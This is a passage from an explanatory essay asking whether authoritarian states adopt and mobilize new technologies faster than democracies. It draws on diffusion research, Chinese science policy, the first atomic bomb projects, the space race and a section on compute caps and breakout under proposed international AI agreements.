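# Do authoritarian states adopt and mobilize new technologies faster than democracies?

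## What does it mean to adopt or mobilize a technology faster?

Political scientists and economists have argued since the early Cold War about whether authoritarian states put new technology to use faster than democracies. An authoritarian state is one where voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many scholars and policymakers assumed the country was becoming a leading technological power. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth had slowed and that judgement looked badly exaggerated, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*. The argument is now about artificial intelligence (AI), in which the United States and China lead.

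One of two competing answers is the command view, which holds that a government can put a technology to work sooner and on a larger scale if it can order firms, people and resources to a task without their consent. Such a government need not wait for markets or legislatures. VandeHei (2026) applies this view to AI in *Inside China's mind on AI*, arguing that if China catches up in AI capabilities and chips, it will be far better placed than the United States to impose the technology across its society.

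According to the market view, decentralized economies spread broadly useful technologies faster and further because many firms, deciding for themselves, try more uses, drop the bad ones sooner and copy the good ones from each other. A government that directs firms may still reach a single goal first.

### Invention, adoption, diffusion and mobilization

Part of the disagreement comes from people using "faster" for different events. Invention is the first working version of a technology anywhere. Adoption is its first use by a given firm, household or country. Diffusion is its spread among all who could use it inside a country, which usually takes years or decades. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, explains that users have to learn new skills, someone has to build the supporting infrastructure, and businesses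 often have to reorganize. Mobilization is the rapid redirection of existing people, money and equipment to one national goal. A crash programme is a state mobilization project with one defined technical goal and a deadline.

One country can be faster than another at inventing, first adopting and mobilizing a technology, yet slower at diffusion, its spread among users. In an invented country, Arva, engineers at a state institute build the first solar pump for irrigation, and a state farm installs it a year later. Farmers in Belmar, also invented, see their first one four years after that. But dealers in Belmar sell the pump on credit and local mechanics learn to repair it, and after fifteen years 70 percent of Belmar's farms have one, compared with 10 percent of Arva's. Then both countries have a drought. Arva's government orders its tractor factories to build pumps for the ten largest reservoirs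 and finishes in six months, while Belmar spends two years settling who will pay.

Something close to this happened in the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. Ding's Foreign Policy Research Institute essay cites a comparison of countries across nine technological domains, in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout its economy. In 1969, twelve years after Sputnik, the Central Intelligence Agency found no major branch of Soviet industry whose average technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe. Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for this combination of strength in producing new technology and weakness in spreading it. Gaps this wide are unusual. A country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, so the two abilities often go together.

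### How economists measure diffusion

The oldest method counts adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of American corn land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed, and found curves in the shape of a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. The standard formula for such a curve is

share(t) = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where t is time, L is the share that the technology reaches in the long run, b sets the speed of the climb and a places the curve earlier or later on the calendar. Adoption runs fastest at the midpoint, when the share is half of L.

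A count of adopters doesn't show how much each one uses the technology, because a firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with one on every desk. Fink and colleagues, building on work by the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors, therefore estimate two quantities for each country and technology. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. Intensity of use is how much of the country's production or population uses the technology once it arrives, which researchers infer from figures such as telephones installed or kilowatt-hours of electricity per person. On a graph of a country's use over time, a longer lag shifts the curve to the right, while lower intensity shifts it down and keeps the country below the others even in the long run.

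Differences in how intensively countries use a technology can be measured as a lag in years. In 1994, Vietnam had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, a gap of 14 years.

Across 31 technologies and 139 countries, the average adoption lag is 41 years. Lags range from two years for 4G mobile networks to well over a century for textile spindles and for steam and motor ships. Developing economies use a technology, on average, at about 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones. For technologies invented before 1990, poorer countries narrowed the gap with richer ones in how soon they adopted a technology, but fell further behind in how intensively they used it. For 4G, developing economies are at 135 percent of the advanced level, but this figure deserves some caution because the data count people who live within reach of a 4G network, whether or not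 they own a phone.

Intensity matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve over time and can be used in most industries. One well-equipped laboratory or showcase factory does little for a national economy; the gains come when ordinary firms reorganize their work around the technology. Intensity matters least for nuclear weapons, because a state needs only a few sites to build them. AI has features of both. Its use in offices and factories depends on diffusion, but a government that wants one exceptionally capable system has a single technical goal, like the builders of the first atomic bomb.

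### Political regime and economic system

"Authoritarian" describes how rulers hold power, not who decides what factories make. Under central planning, state bodies set output targets and allocate materials and investment. In a market economy, firms make most of those choices and answer to customers and investors. Either economic system can exist under an authoritarian or a democratic government.

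| | Firms and markets decide most production | State bodies own or direct much of production |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | United States today | Britain after 1945, with state-owned coal mines and railways; the United States during the Second World War |
| **Authoritarian state** | China today, with competing firms under strong state direction | Soviet Union, with central planning |

A democracy can go far in commanding its economy during a war. In early 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars and turned the plants over to military work, and Americans still voted in the elections of 1942 and 1944. All governments have some power to command industry, but they differ in how widely and how long they may use it, and in who can stop them.

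China fits its cell less neatly than the other examples do. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026, and reports a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. But the systems meant to achieve this come from companies, including Moonshot, that compete for users at home and abroad. A Soviet ministry would have assigned the job to an institute and set its output. Evidence that Soviet industry spread technology slowly may therefore be evidence against central planning, but weak evidence about a one-party state with competing firms. Likewise, China's success in an industry may owe as much to competition as to the Communist Party's authority.

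### Why a comparison of two countries proves little

If AI spreads faster in China than in the United States over the next five years, that alone won't show that China's regime was the cause. The two countries differ in many other ways that also affect how fast AI spreads, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the effect of the regime from the effects of those other differences, a problem statisticians call confounding.

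Income is the most obvious confounder. Richer countries demand more of the goods that embody advanced technology, which is why Fink and colleagues include national income in their model. Most rich countries are also democracies, so a simple comparison of regimes partly reflects differences in income.

Comparing total adoption can also mislead because countries differ in size. According to VandeHei, firms in China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Government policy may explain part of this, but China also has an enormous manufacturing sector and an ageing population, both of which would raise demand for robots under any government.

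Being behind the technological frontier, the best practice anywhere in the world, can help a country adopt technology faster. It can copy what others have tested and may have less old equipment to replace. Economists call these the "advantages of backwardness", and the rapid catching up they allow can be mistaken for the achievement of the government in power.

Access to foreign technology matters even for the richest economies. Ding's Foreign Policy Research Institute essay cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of productivity improvements in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains that American companies develop the most capable AI chips and that Washington limits China's supply of them. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has an obvious interest in that policy, but the restriction itself is not in dispute. If Chinese AI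 lags, export controls could be the reason, in which case the lag would not be evidence of how well an authoritarian state handles technology.

Differences between countries also set a rough upper limit on how much regime type could explain. Fink and colleagues divide the variation in adoption lags into fixed differences between technologies and between countries. Considered separately, technologies account for about 58 percent of the variation and countries for about 28 percent. When a model includes both, the share attributable only to countries drops to about 14 percent. That share covers every lasting feature of a country, including its geography, schools and form of government. It would not capture a regime's advantage in only some technologies, such as weapons but not consumer goods. The result is therefore evidence against a large general advantage, but it does not rule out a narrower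 one.

### Compute caps and breakout

The dispute matters for the design of international limits on AI. One such limit is a cap on the compute, meaning chips and processing capacity, that anyone may use to train an AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a cap led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. To make cheating hard, the proposal would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

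No such agreement exists. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

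Breakout is a state's rapid move to build AI beyond the limits of an agreement that it has left or is breaking. Breakout time is the time between deciding to do this and completing the forbidden system. Both terms come from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran limited the country's enrichment capacity and uranium stockpile so that, for at least ten years, it would have needed a year or more to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By March 2022, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had exceeded its limits, the US estimate was as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government thought it more likely to use secret ones.

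*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post from September 2026, applies the idea to AI. It proposes limits strict enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted to gravely dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide because AI models speed up the development of their successors, so the final steps may go much faster than expected.

A state can break out of an AI agreement openly or in secret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends that an agreement allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, and a state could use such a clause and then race in the open. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of that proposal for a US-Chinese slowdown of AI development, gives rough personal estimates for both routes: about a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years,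 and about a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes it or is on course to. An open race rewards large-scale mobilization, while a covert project is limited to the chips and people a government can hide.

Speed matters because the other side needs time to react. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower cheats while the pause still has long to run, the leader keeps its lead only when

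D + ℓ < T

where D is the time it takes to detect the violation, ℓ the time it takes to restart the leader's own programme, and T the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's illustrative scenario T is 12 months at the start of the pause. The stock of chips keeps growing, however, and after a year of full compliance T has fallen to 8.6 months, after two years to 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would be quick enough on the first day and too late a year afterwards.

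Designers of an agreement therefore have to judge how fast each party could move. In Gan's model, halving the time left for a response doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and neither country will accept more monitoring than the deal is worth to it. If the command view is right, the Chinese government may be able to break out faster than its stock of chips suggests, and Washington would need earlier warning. The market view gives less reason to fear this, but a large and flexible private AI industry could also change course quickly, leaving Beijing less time to respond.

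## When does central command give speed?

Giving orders makes a government faster only if the orders achieve something that prices and contracts cannot. Supporters of the command view can point to five such advantages. Each has drawbacks, which matter least when the goal is narrow and the government already knows what success would look like.

### What orders can do

The most familiar advantage of central command is that fewer people can block a decision. Suppose ten offices must approve a project, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing. The project has only about a 35 percent chance of approval (0.9^10), and if each office takes a month in turn, approval takes ten months. China's leaders faced this problem with their nuclear weapons project and in 1962 gave it a commission of its own. According to *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung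 and colleagues, 2023), Premier Zhou Enlai led both the commission, a Communist Party body, and the government whose ministries had to carry out its decisions. This let him coordinate 26 ministries and 900 other organizations while reporting directly to Mao Zedong and the Party's top leadership. The drawback is that when fewer offices can block projects, some bad ones go ahead that would otherwise have been stopped.

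Governments can also requisition people and materials that money cannot buy quickly. If only a few hundred people in a country can do a job, offering higher salaries mostly raises their pay, because training more of them takes years. A government can instead assign them to a project, as Chinese officials did when they commandeered the scarcest experts and equipment for priority projects. American officials did much the same during the Second World War. Copper was short, so the Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb programme, borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. Such transfers sacrifice whatever the people and materials would otherwise have produced, so a country can use them for a handful of projects but cannot run its whole economy this way.

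Some investments are useless unless others are made at the same time. A steel mill needs a railway to bring its coal, and the railway needs the mill's freight. Suppose each costs 10 to build and the two together earn 30, but either alone earns nothing. An investor who doubts that the other project will be built keeps the money, although both investors would profit if both built. A government can order the two at once, which development economists call a "big push". Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Naughton and colleagues quote, applies this reasoning to advanced technology, which requires research, engineering and production in many sectors together. He overstates the case in claiming that only a government has the authority to coordinate them, since a single company can own both the mill and the railway, or two owners can sign a contract. The argument is strongest for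 systems too large or too risky for any firm.

A state can also fund several approaches at once and accept losses on the ones that fail. If each technical route has an independent 40 percent chance of working by the deadline, pursuing three in parallel gives a 78 percent chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.6^3). The Manhattan Project's managers built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium, and the two routes produced a bomb at almost the same time, as the political scientist Jacques Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Private investors also fund many failures for the sake of a few successes, but they need something to sell at the end. A state's willingness to accept losses can also keep a hopeless project alive, as it did in Libya.

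Finally, a ruler who faces no election can plan further ahead. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 set up 16 centrally directed "megaprojects", and another 15-year plan, which the government has never published, began in 2021. Such long-term planning helps explain why the writer Dan Wang calls China an "engineering state". But a ruler no one can remove can also change course suddenly, as Mao did in 1966 with the Cultural Revolution, which did great damage to Chinese science.

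### Gerschenkron and the latecomer's state

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the best-known historical argument for state direction in a 1952 essay, "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective". Latecomers can borrow technology, he reasoned, but they must build larger and more expensive plants than the pioneers did. Private savings had been enough to fund early British textile mills. In Germany, large banks had to gather the capital and steer it into heavy industry. Russia was too poor, and its merchants too little trusted, for banks to do this, so in the 1890s the state raised money through heavy taxes, built railways and placed generous orders with new steel and machinery works.

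Russian officials could direct investment with some confidence because they could already see from British and German factories what to build. Gerschenkron also observed that banks took over much of the state's role as Russian industry matured before the First World War. On his account, state direction helps most when a country is far behind the technological frontier, and helps less as the country catches up. But he studied countries that did industrialize, and a fair test would also count the many poor states whose powerful rulers never managed to industrialize them.

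### China's whole-nation system

Chinese officials use the term "whole-nation system" for concentrating a country's resources on a priority goal. In a speech to China's scientific academies, Xi Jinping (2024) praised the socialist system's advantages in "concentrating resources to accomplish major projects".

Chinese leaders have repeatedly turned to this system when they felt under threat. Naughton and colleagues count three earlier top-level commissions, which followed the break with the Soviet Union, the Western sanctions of 1989, and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A fourth, the Central Science and Technology Commission, dates from 2023. The first commission's work led to an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite between 1964 and 1970. But the older efforts concentrated on a few military goals and relied heavily on absorbing and reverse-engineering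 foreign technology.

The current doctrine is broader and gives companies a larger role. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies* (2022), a commission under Xi adopted a guideline in September 2022 that is meant to work within a market economy. It calls for stronger Party leadership over major projects and a "dominant position" for enterprises in innovation. In October 2025 the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) called for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end equipment, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing.

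The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, in Euclera's translation, repeats the phrase and gives some of the methods. Officials are to open key projects to competition, arrange races between rival approaches, and try out prizes and payment on completion. For basic research, the plan promises long-term funding and tolerance of failure. It also promises scientists more freedom to choose technical routes and spend their budgets, which suggests that Chinese planners see a danger in directing research too closely.

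Most of the targets already exist abroad. *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), from the Center for Strategic Translation, explains that party leaders usually apply the term "key core technologies" to products that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. This is the situation Gerschenkron described, in which a country can see who is ahead and knows what it needs to build. Naughton and colleagues note that the leadership now also wants original innovation, for which the old system offers less of a model. They expect Chinese science to suffer greatly from subordinating research to security, losing international collaboration and using market incentives more narrowly.

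Xi extended the doctrine to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He urged officials to make full use of the new system and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, according to the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In Webster and Loke's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (2025), the independent researcher Kristy Loke interprets the doctrine as less commanding than it sounds. She thinks it combines strong state support with an admission that the market, not the government, delivers the breakthroughs. She adds that Beijing had worked to widen access to compute and data instead of putting key resources behind a few chosen companies.

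Official texts show what leaders intend, but they are poor evidence that the system works. In a 2026 speech, which Tracking People's Daily translated in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, Xi credited the new system with useful experience in organizing research, but he also complained of wasted research funds, duplicated spending and the low share of scientific results that reach production.

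### The first five atomic bombs

The atomic bomb should suit central command better than almost any other technology, because it needs no customers and a test explosion shows whether the design works. The table uses Hymans's dates to show how long each government took to carry out its first test after deciding to build a bomb. The last column shows what each project gained from work done elsewhere.

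| Country | Government | Decision | First test | Years | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy, at war | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British research and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | Authoritarian | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen American design, captured German uranium |
| Britain | Democracy | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | Its scientists' wartime work in the United States |
| France | Democracy | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | Some scientists' wartime work in Canada |
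| China | Authoritarian | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 |

The three democracies took five years on average, and the two authoritarian states took six and a half. Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and the dates are disputable. The Soviet Union, for instance, had a small research project from 1943, and counting from then would give it six years instead of four. Hymans warns that lists of nuclear projects are unreliable because governments conceal so much.

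The United States built an atomic bomb faster than the other four countries, even though it was the only one that had to find out whether a bomb would work at all. It was also the richest, and it could use central command in wartime. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had priority for scarce materials. The American record is therefore evidence that central command can be fast and that a democracy can use it.

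Every later bomb project started with a large advantage. Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible, so no government after 1945 had to fear spending a fortune on something physically impossible. The US government also published the Smyth Report within days of the bombing. The report left out the details of bomb design but showed which methods of producing nuclear material had worked.

Soviet spies supplied much of the remaining information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet leadership chose to copy it for the first test, although its own scientists had a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. The historian David Holloway has estimated that without espionage the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952 rather than 1949. That would put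 the Soviet time at six or seven years, close to the British and French figures. Even with the stolen design, Soviet industry still had to find uranium ore, build reactors and extract the plutonium, and it used large numbers of prisoners for the construction work.

Foreign help had a more mixed effect in China. Soviet specialists trained Chinese scientists and supplied equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, but Moscow withdrew them in 1960 and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. Chinese scientists had to complete the work largely on their own, but they still tested a bomb three years ahead of the original target date, although China was far poorer than the other four countries.

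### Sputnik and the Moon

The Soviet space programme gives a cleaner comparison, because the same regime won one race and later lost another. Its engineers launched Sputnik in October 1957 on the R-7, a rocket they had built to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The state had put talent and money into that missile for years. The scientific satellite they had planned to launch was behind schedule, so the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, replaced it with a simple 84-kilogram sphere containing a radio transmitter. Soviet engineers also built capable computers for missile defence, which had similar priority.

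American engineers were not far behind the Soviets. In 1956 the US Army's rocket team flew a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its final stage had been live. But President Eisenhower's administration had given the satellite project to a Navy group. The Army team received the order to launch a satellite in November 1957 and had one in orbit 84 days later. The Soviet lead in 1957 owed more to American priorities than to any inability of a democracy to move quickly.

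The positions were reversed in the race to the Moon. President Kennedy set the goal of a landing in 1961, and Congress paid for it. A single civilian agency, NASA, directed the work of about 400,000 people, most of them in private companies. The Soviet leadership formally committed to a landing only in August 1964, and still divided the money and the work among rival design bureaus. Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading builder of rocket engines, quarrelled over which fuel to use. Korolev had to turn to a bureau that specialized in aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were smaller, so the first stage of his N1 Moon rocket needed 30 of them.

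The Soviet team had no stand for test-firing the N1 rocket's complete first stage, so faults appeared only in flight. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. One wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before American astronauts landed on the Moon.

Money explains part of this outcome, because the American economy was much larger and NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget at its peak. But the Soviet state had the power to settle the rivalry between its designers, and its leaders did not do so in time, so authoritarian rule did not produce unified command. The elected American government chose unified command and sustained it through three presidencies. Soviet engineers also had no finished Moon rocket to copy, as they had with the bomb, and this difference matters for the command view.

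### Why did later nuclear projects become slower?

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer on average than earlier ones, even though more was known about the technology by then, which suggests that knowledge does not decide how fast a state can build a bomb. He counts 17 serious projects up to 2010. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began in 1970 or later succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. South Africa needed five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

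He explains this by how rulers manage their scientists and engineers. These experts work well when they have ample resources, control over how they do their work and an emotional commitment to the goal, often through national pride. Rulers destroy these conditions when they impose technical decisions, reward flatterers or set experts against each other. A ruler who badly wants the bomb can make matters worse, because he is likely to interfere more.

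Hymans argues that state institutions largely determine whether rulers interfere. He borrows two ideal types from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, established rules and professional norms make it hard for leaders to override experts. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power is personal, and officials expect the ruler to intervene. Most states fall between the two. This distinction is not the same as the one between democracy and authoritarian rule. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans finds respect for professional work behind the Soviet bomb as well as the American, British and French ones.

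A dictator can choose to leave experts alone, as happened with Soviet physicists. In 1949 Soviet ideologists were preparing a conference to condemn modern physics, much as they had condemned genetics the year before. The authorities called it off, by most accounts because the physicists warned that an atomic bomb could not be built without relativity and quantum mechanics. Geneticists had no comparable way to protect their field.

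China is the hardest case for Hymans, because Mao's rule was highly personal and the project still succeeded. He gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise above political loyalty. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Hymans also argues that the project advanced when the more orderly faction around Liu Shaoqi had more power than Mao's, and suffered when Mao's faction was stronger. The project was lucky in its timing too, since the bomb exploded in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution began. During the Cultural Revolution, top scientists from the nuclear submarine project ended up working on pig farms.

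Hymans's example of failure is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium, the material a uranium bomb requires. He blames distrustful and domineering leadership and dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers. In Yugoslavia, Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb project after India's nuclear test in 1974, but poor organization and the emigration of scientists to the West had already weakened the country's nuclear programme, according to a Carnegie Endowment review (2013).

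Other specialists accept that bad management slowed many projects but doubt that it explains as much as Hymans believes. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history under highly personal rule. Respect for experts can therefore exist without the institutions that are supposed to produce it. He also thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly, since the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war.

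Gaurav Kampani questions the Iraqi evidence. Saddam largely left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, restricted the exchange of information between teams and insisted on an alternative to the proven American method of enriching uranium with large magnets. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and a strong industrial base. Kampani asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons if personal rule ruined its nuclear project. He also finds more political interference in Mao's nuclear project, which succeeded, than in Saddam's.

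Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome, and that Saddam's control became suffocating only after his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. The first point is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a success under personal rule could always be credited to a gifted manager. The scientists' poor results before 1987 are still hard to explain by meddling, although weak institutions more broadly could explain them.

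### Iraq and Libya from the archives

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) reaches a different judgement on Iraq, concluding that it would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The book draws on archives and on interviews with scientists and decision makers from Iraq and Libya. Libya's project failed repeatedly over three decades before Muammar Gaddafi abandoned it in 2003.

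*Unclear Physics* attributes the difference to state capacity, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the book. State capacity is a government's practical ability to plan, staff and supervise complicated work. An authoritarian ruler may have unlimited formal power but no officials who can tell him whether his scientists are making progress. Lack of money cannot explain the failures, since both projects were well funded and both countries received international assistance, including from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Asmussen notes in a review of the book.

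Her account fits Kampani's evidence better than one in which the ruler interferes constantly. In a weak state, experts who are left alone can make mistakes that nobody catches. Professional autonomy works when other professionals check the results, which requires scientific institutions that Iraq had only in part and Libya hardly had at all.

In 2013, Hymans challenged the claim that Iraq came close to a bomb, arguing that it was nowhere near a breakthrough and that waiting patiently for one would have been out of character for Saddam. The two scholars agree that Iraq had not made any usable bomb material by 1991, but they disagree about how fast the remaining work would have gone, and the war made it impossible to find out. State capacity can also be a circular explanation, because researchers who don't measure it separately from the project may call a state capable just because it built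 a bomb. North Korea built one despite being unable to feed its population in the 1990s, so the relevant capacity may be quite narrow.

### Regime, autonomy or a design to copy?

Hymans's 17 projects, sorted by type of government, fit poorly with the command view. The five clear democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) all succeeded. The six states that gave up (Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria) all spent most or all of their projects under authoritarian rule. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea succeeded under authoritarian governments, but results varied much more among authoritarian states than among democracies.

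This pattern doesn't prove that democracy helps. All five democracies began before 1970, when foreign pressure against new nuclear states was weaker. South Korea stopped largely because the United States insisted, and Syria lost its suspected reactor to an Israeli air strike, so programs did not always end because of technical failure. Still, the record contains no sign of a general authoritarian advantage, even in the kind of project where central command is supposed to help most.

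A known design helped a great deal, but only in states that could use it. The Soviet Union had capable physicists and heavy industry, and the stolen plans probably saved it years. Iraq began four decades later with far more published science available, but its engineers still couldn't enrich enough uranium. Copying also reduces the risk of political interference, because a ruler has less reason to dispute the technical approach when a working example exists.

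Evidence from different regimes most strongly supports professional autonomy, as long as it comes with competent checking. Autonomy matters most when there is nothing to copy, because someone has to choose between uncertain routes and a ruler is rarely the best person to do it. In the Soviet Moon programme, however, Korolev and Glushko were both outstanding engineers with considerable independence, and their project suffered because nobody with authority made them work together.

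## Why might markets spread technologies faster?

The argument that markets spread technologies faster starts from the number of decisions involved. A few officials in Moscow could have decided who would build the Soviet Moon rocket, because there was only one rocket to build. But electric motors had to go into many thousands of workshops, each with its own machines, products and staff, and no single office could have made all those decisions well. Jeffrey Ding explains what it takes to spread a technology through a whole economy, and economists who studied central planning explain why planned economies found this so hard.

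### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding thinks a country's productivity depends more on how many of its industries use general-purpose technologies than on whether it dominates one of the "leading sectors" that many accounts of rising powers emphasize. These are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. If one industry makes 2 percent of a country's output, doubling its productivity adds about 2 percent to the total. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 percent, but in industries that make 60 percent of output, adds 6 percent.

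Such gains arrive slowly because users have to redesign their work. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. *Engines of Power* (2021) explains that the main productivity benefits came only after factories gave each machine its own motor. Ding gives an earlier example in a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). British ironmasters had a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but its main effect on growth came after about 1815, once engineers were using the iron to build precise machines for other industries.

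Each redesign needs somebody who understands both the technology and the industry. A few scientists can invent a better motor, but refitting ten thousand factories takes many competent engineers. Ding therefore gives most weight to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training systems that produce them. During Britain's industrial revolution these included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures. For computing they were university degrees in computer science. Engineers also need contact with firms, universities and each other, so that solutions spread between industries. Common standards help too, because they let the same part or method work in many places.

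Without all this, a country can develop a diffusion deficit, in which it may have excellent laboratories while most of its firms employ nobody who can apply their results.

### The United States and Germany, 1860 to 1890

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) describes the late nineteenth-century United States as a country that spread technology better than it invented it. Ding argues that anyone who looked only at innovation would have misjudged the country's prospects. In his account, the United States trailed Germany in chemistry but led in chemical engineering. Ambitious American chemists went to Germany to study, and no American won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry until 1914, by which time five Germans had.

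Chemical engineers turn reactions that work in a flask into processes that can run all day in a factory. Distilling, filtering and drying are much the same in an oil refinery, a sugar works and a paper mill, so an engineer who has learned them can move between industries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching a four-year course in chemical engineering in 1888. German companies more often paired a chemist with a mechanical engineer, which suited their dye factories but did less to develop a common method. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, recounts how the United States gained its advantage by applying basic chemical processes across many industries.

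A course that began in 1888 can't have had much effect by 1890, so the American lead in chemical engineering was only beginning to form at the end of the period. Machine tools are a better example for these decades. Britain, France and Germany were stronger scientific powers and built sophisticated tools, but American manufacturers used such tools in more industries to make products with interchangeable parts. According to Ding, Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to industry.

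In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". By Ding's count, the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades, and many set up engineering courses. Private bodies such as Philadelphia's Franklin Institute trained more engineers.

A huge home market also made mass production unusually profitable in America, which would have encouraged firms to buy machine tools even if the country had had fewer engineers. Since Britain, Germany and the United States all had market economies, comparing them can't show that markets spread technologies faster than planning does. The Morrill Act, which is central to Ding's explanation, was also a government programme.

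Ding's later case, Japan, raises similar doubts. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses used computers more widely, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s. The political scientist David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan's smaller population and its failure to reform its economy explain more of the difference than computer use does. Ding replies that he is comparing productivity and economic size, not population, and that Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s. His reply answers the point about population but not the one about Japan's failure to reform, which could have slowed both growth and the spread of computers.

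Ding doesn't specify which institutions produce the right engineers. He raises only the possibility that decentralized systems respond better when the demand for skills changes. He also stressed on a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his claim is about productivity, and he doesn't offer it as a complete account of how countries become powerful. The stronger argument for markets comes from research on planning.

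### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

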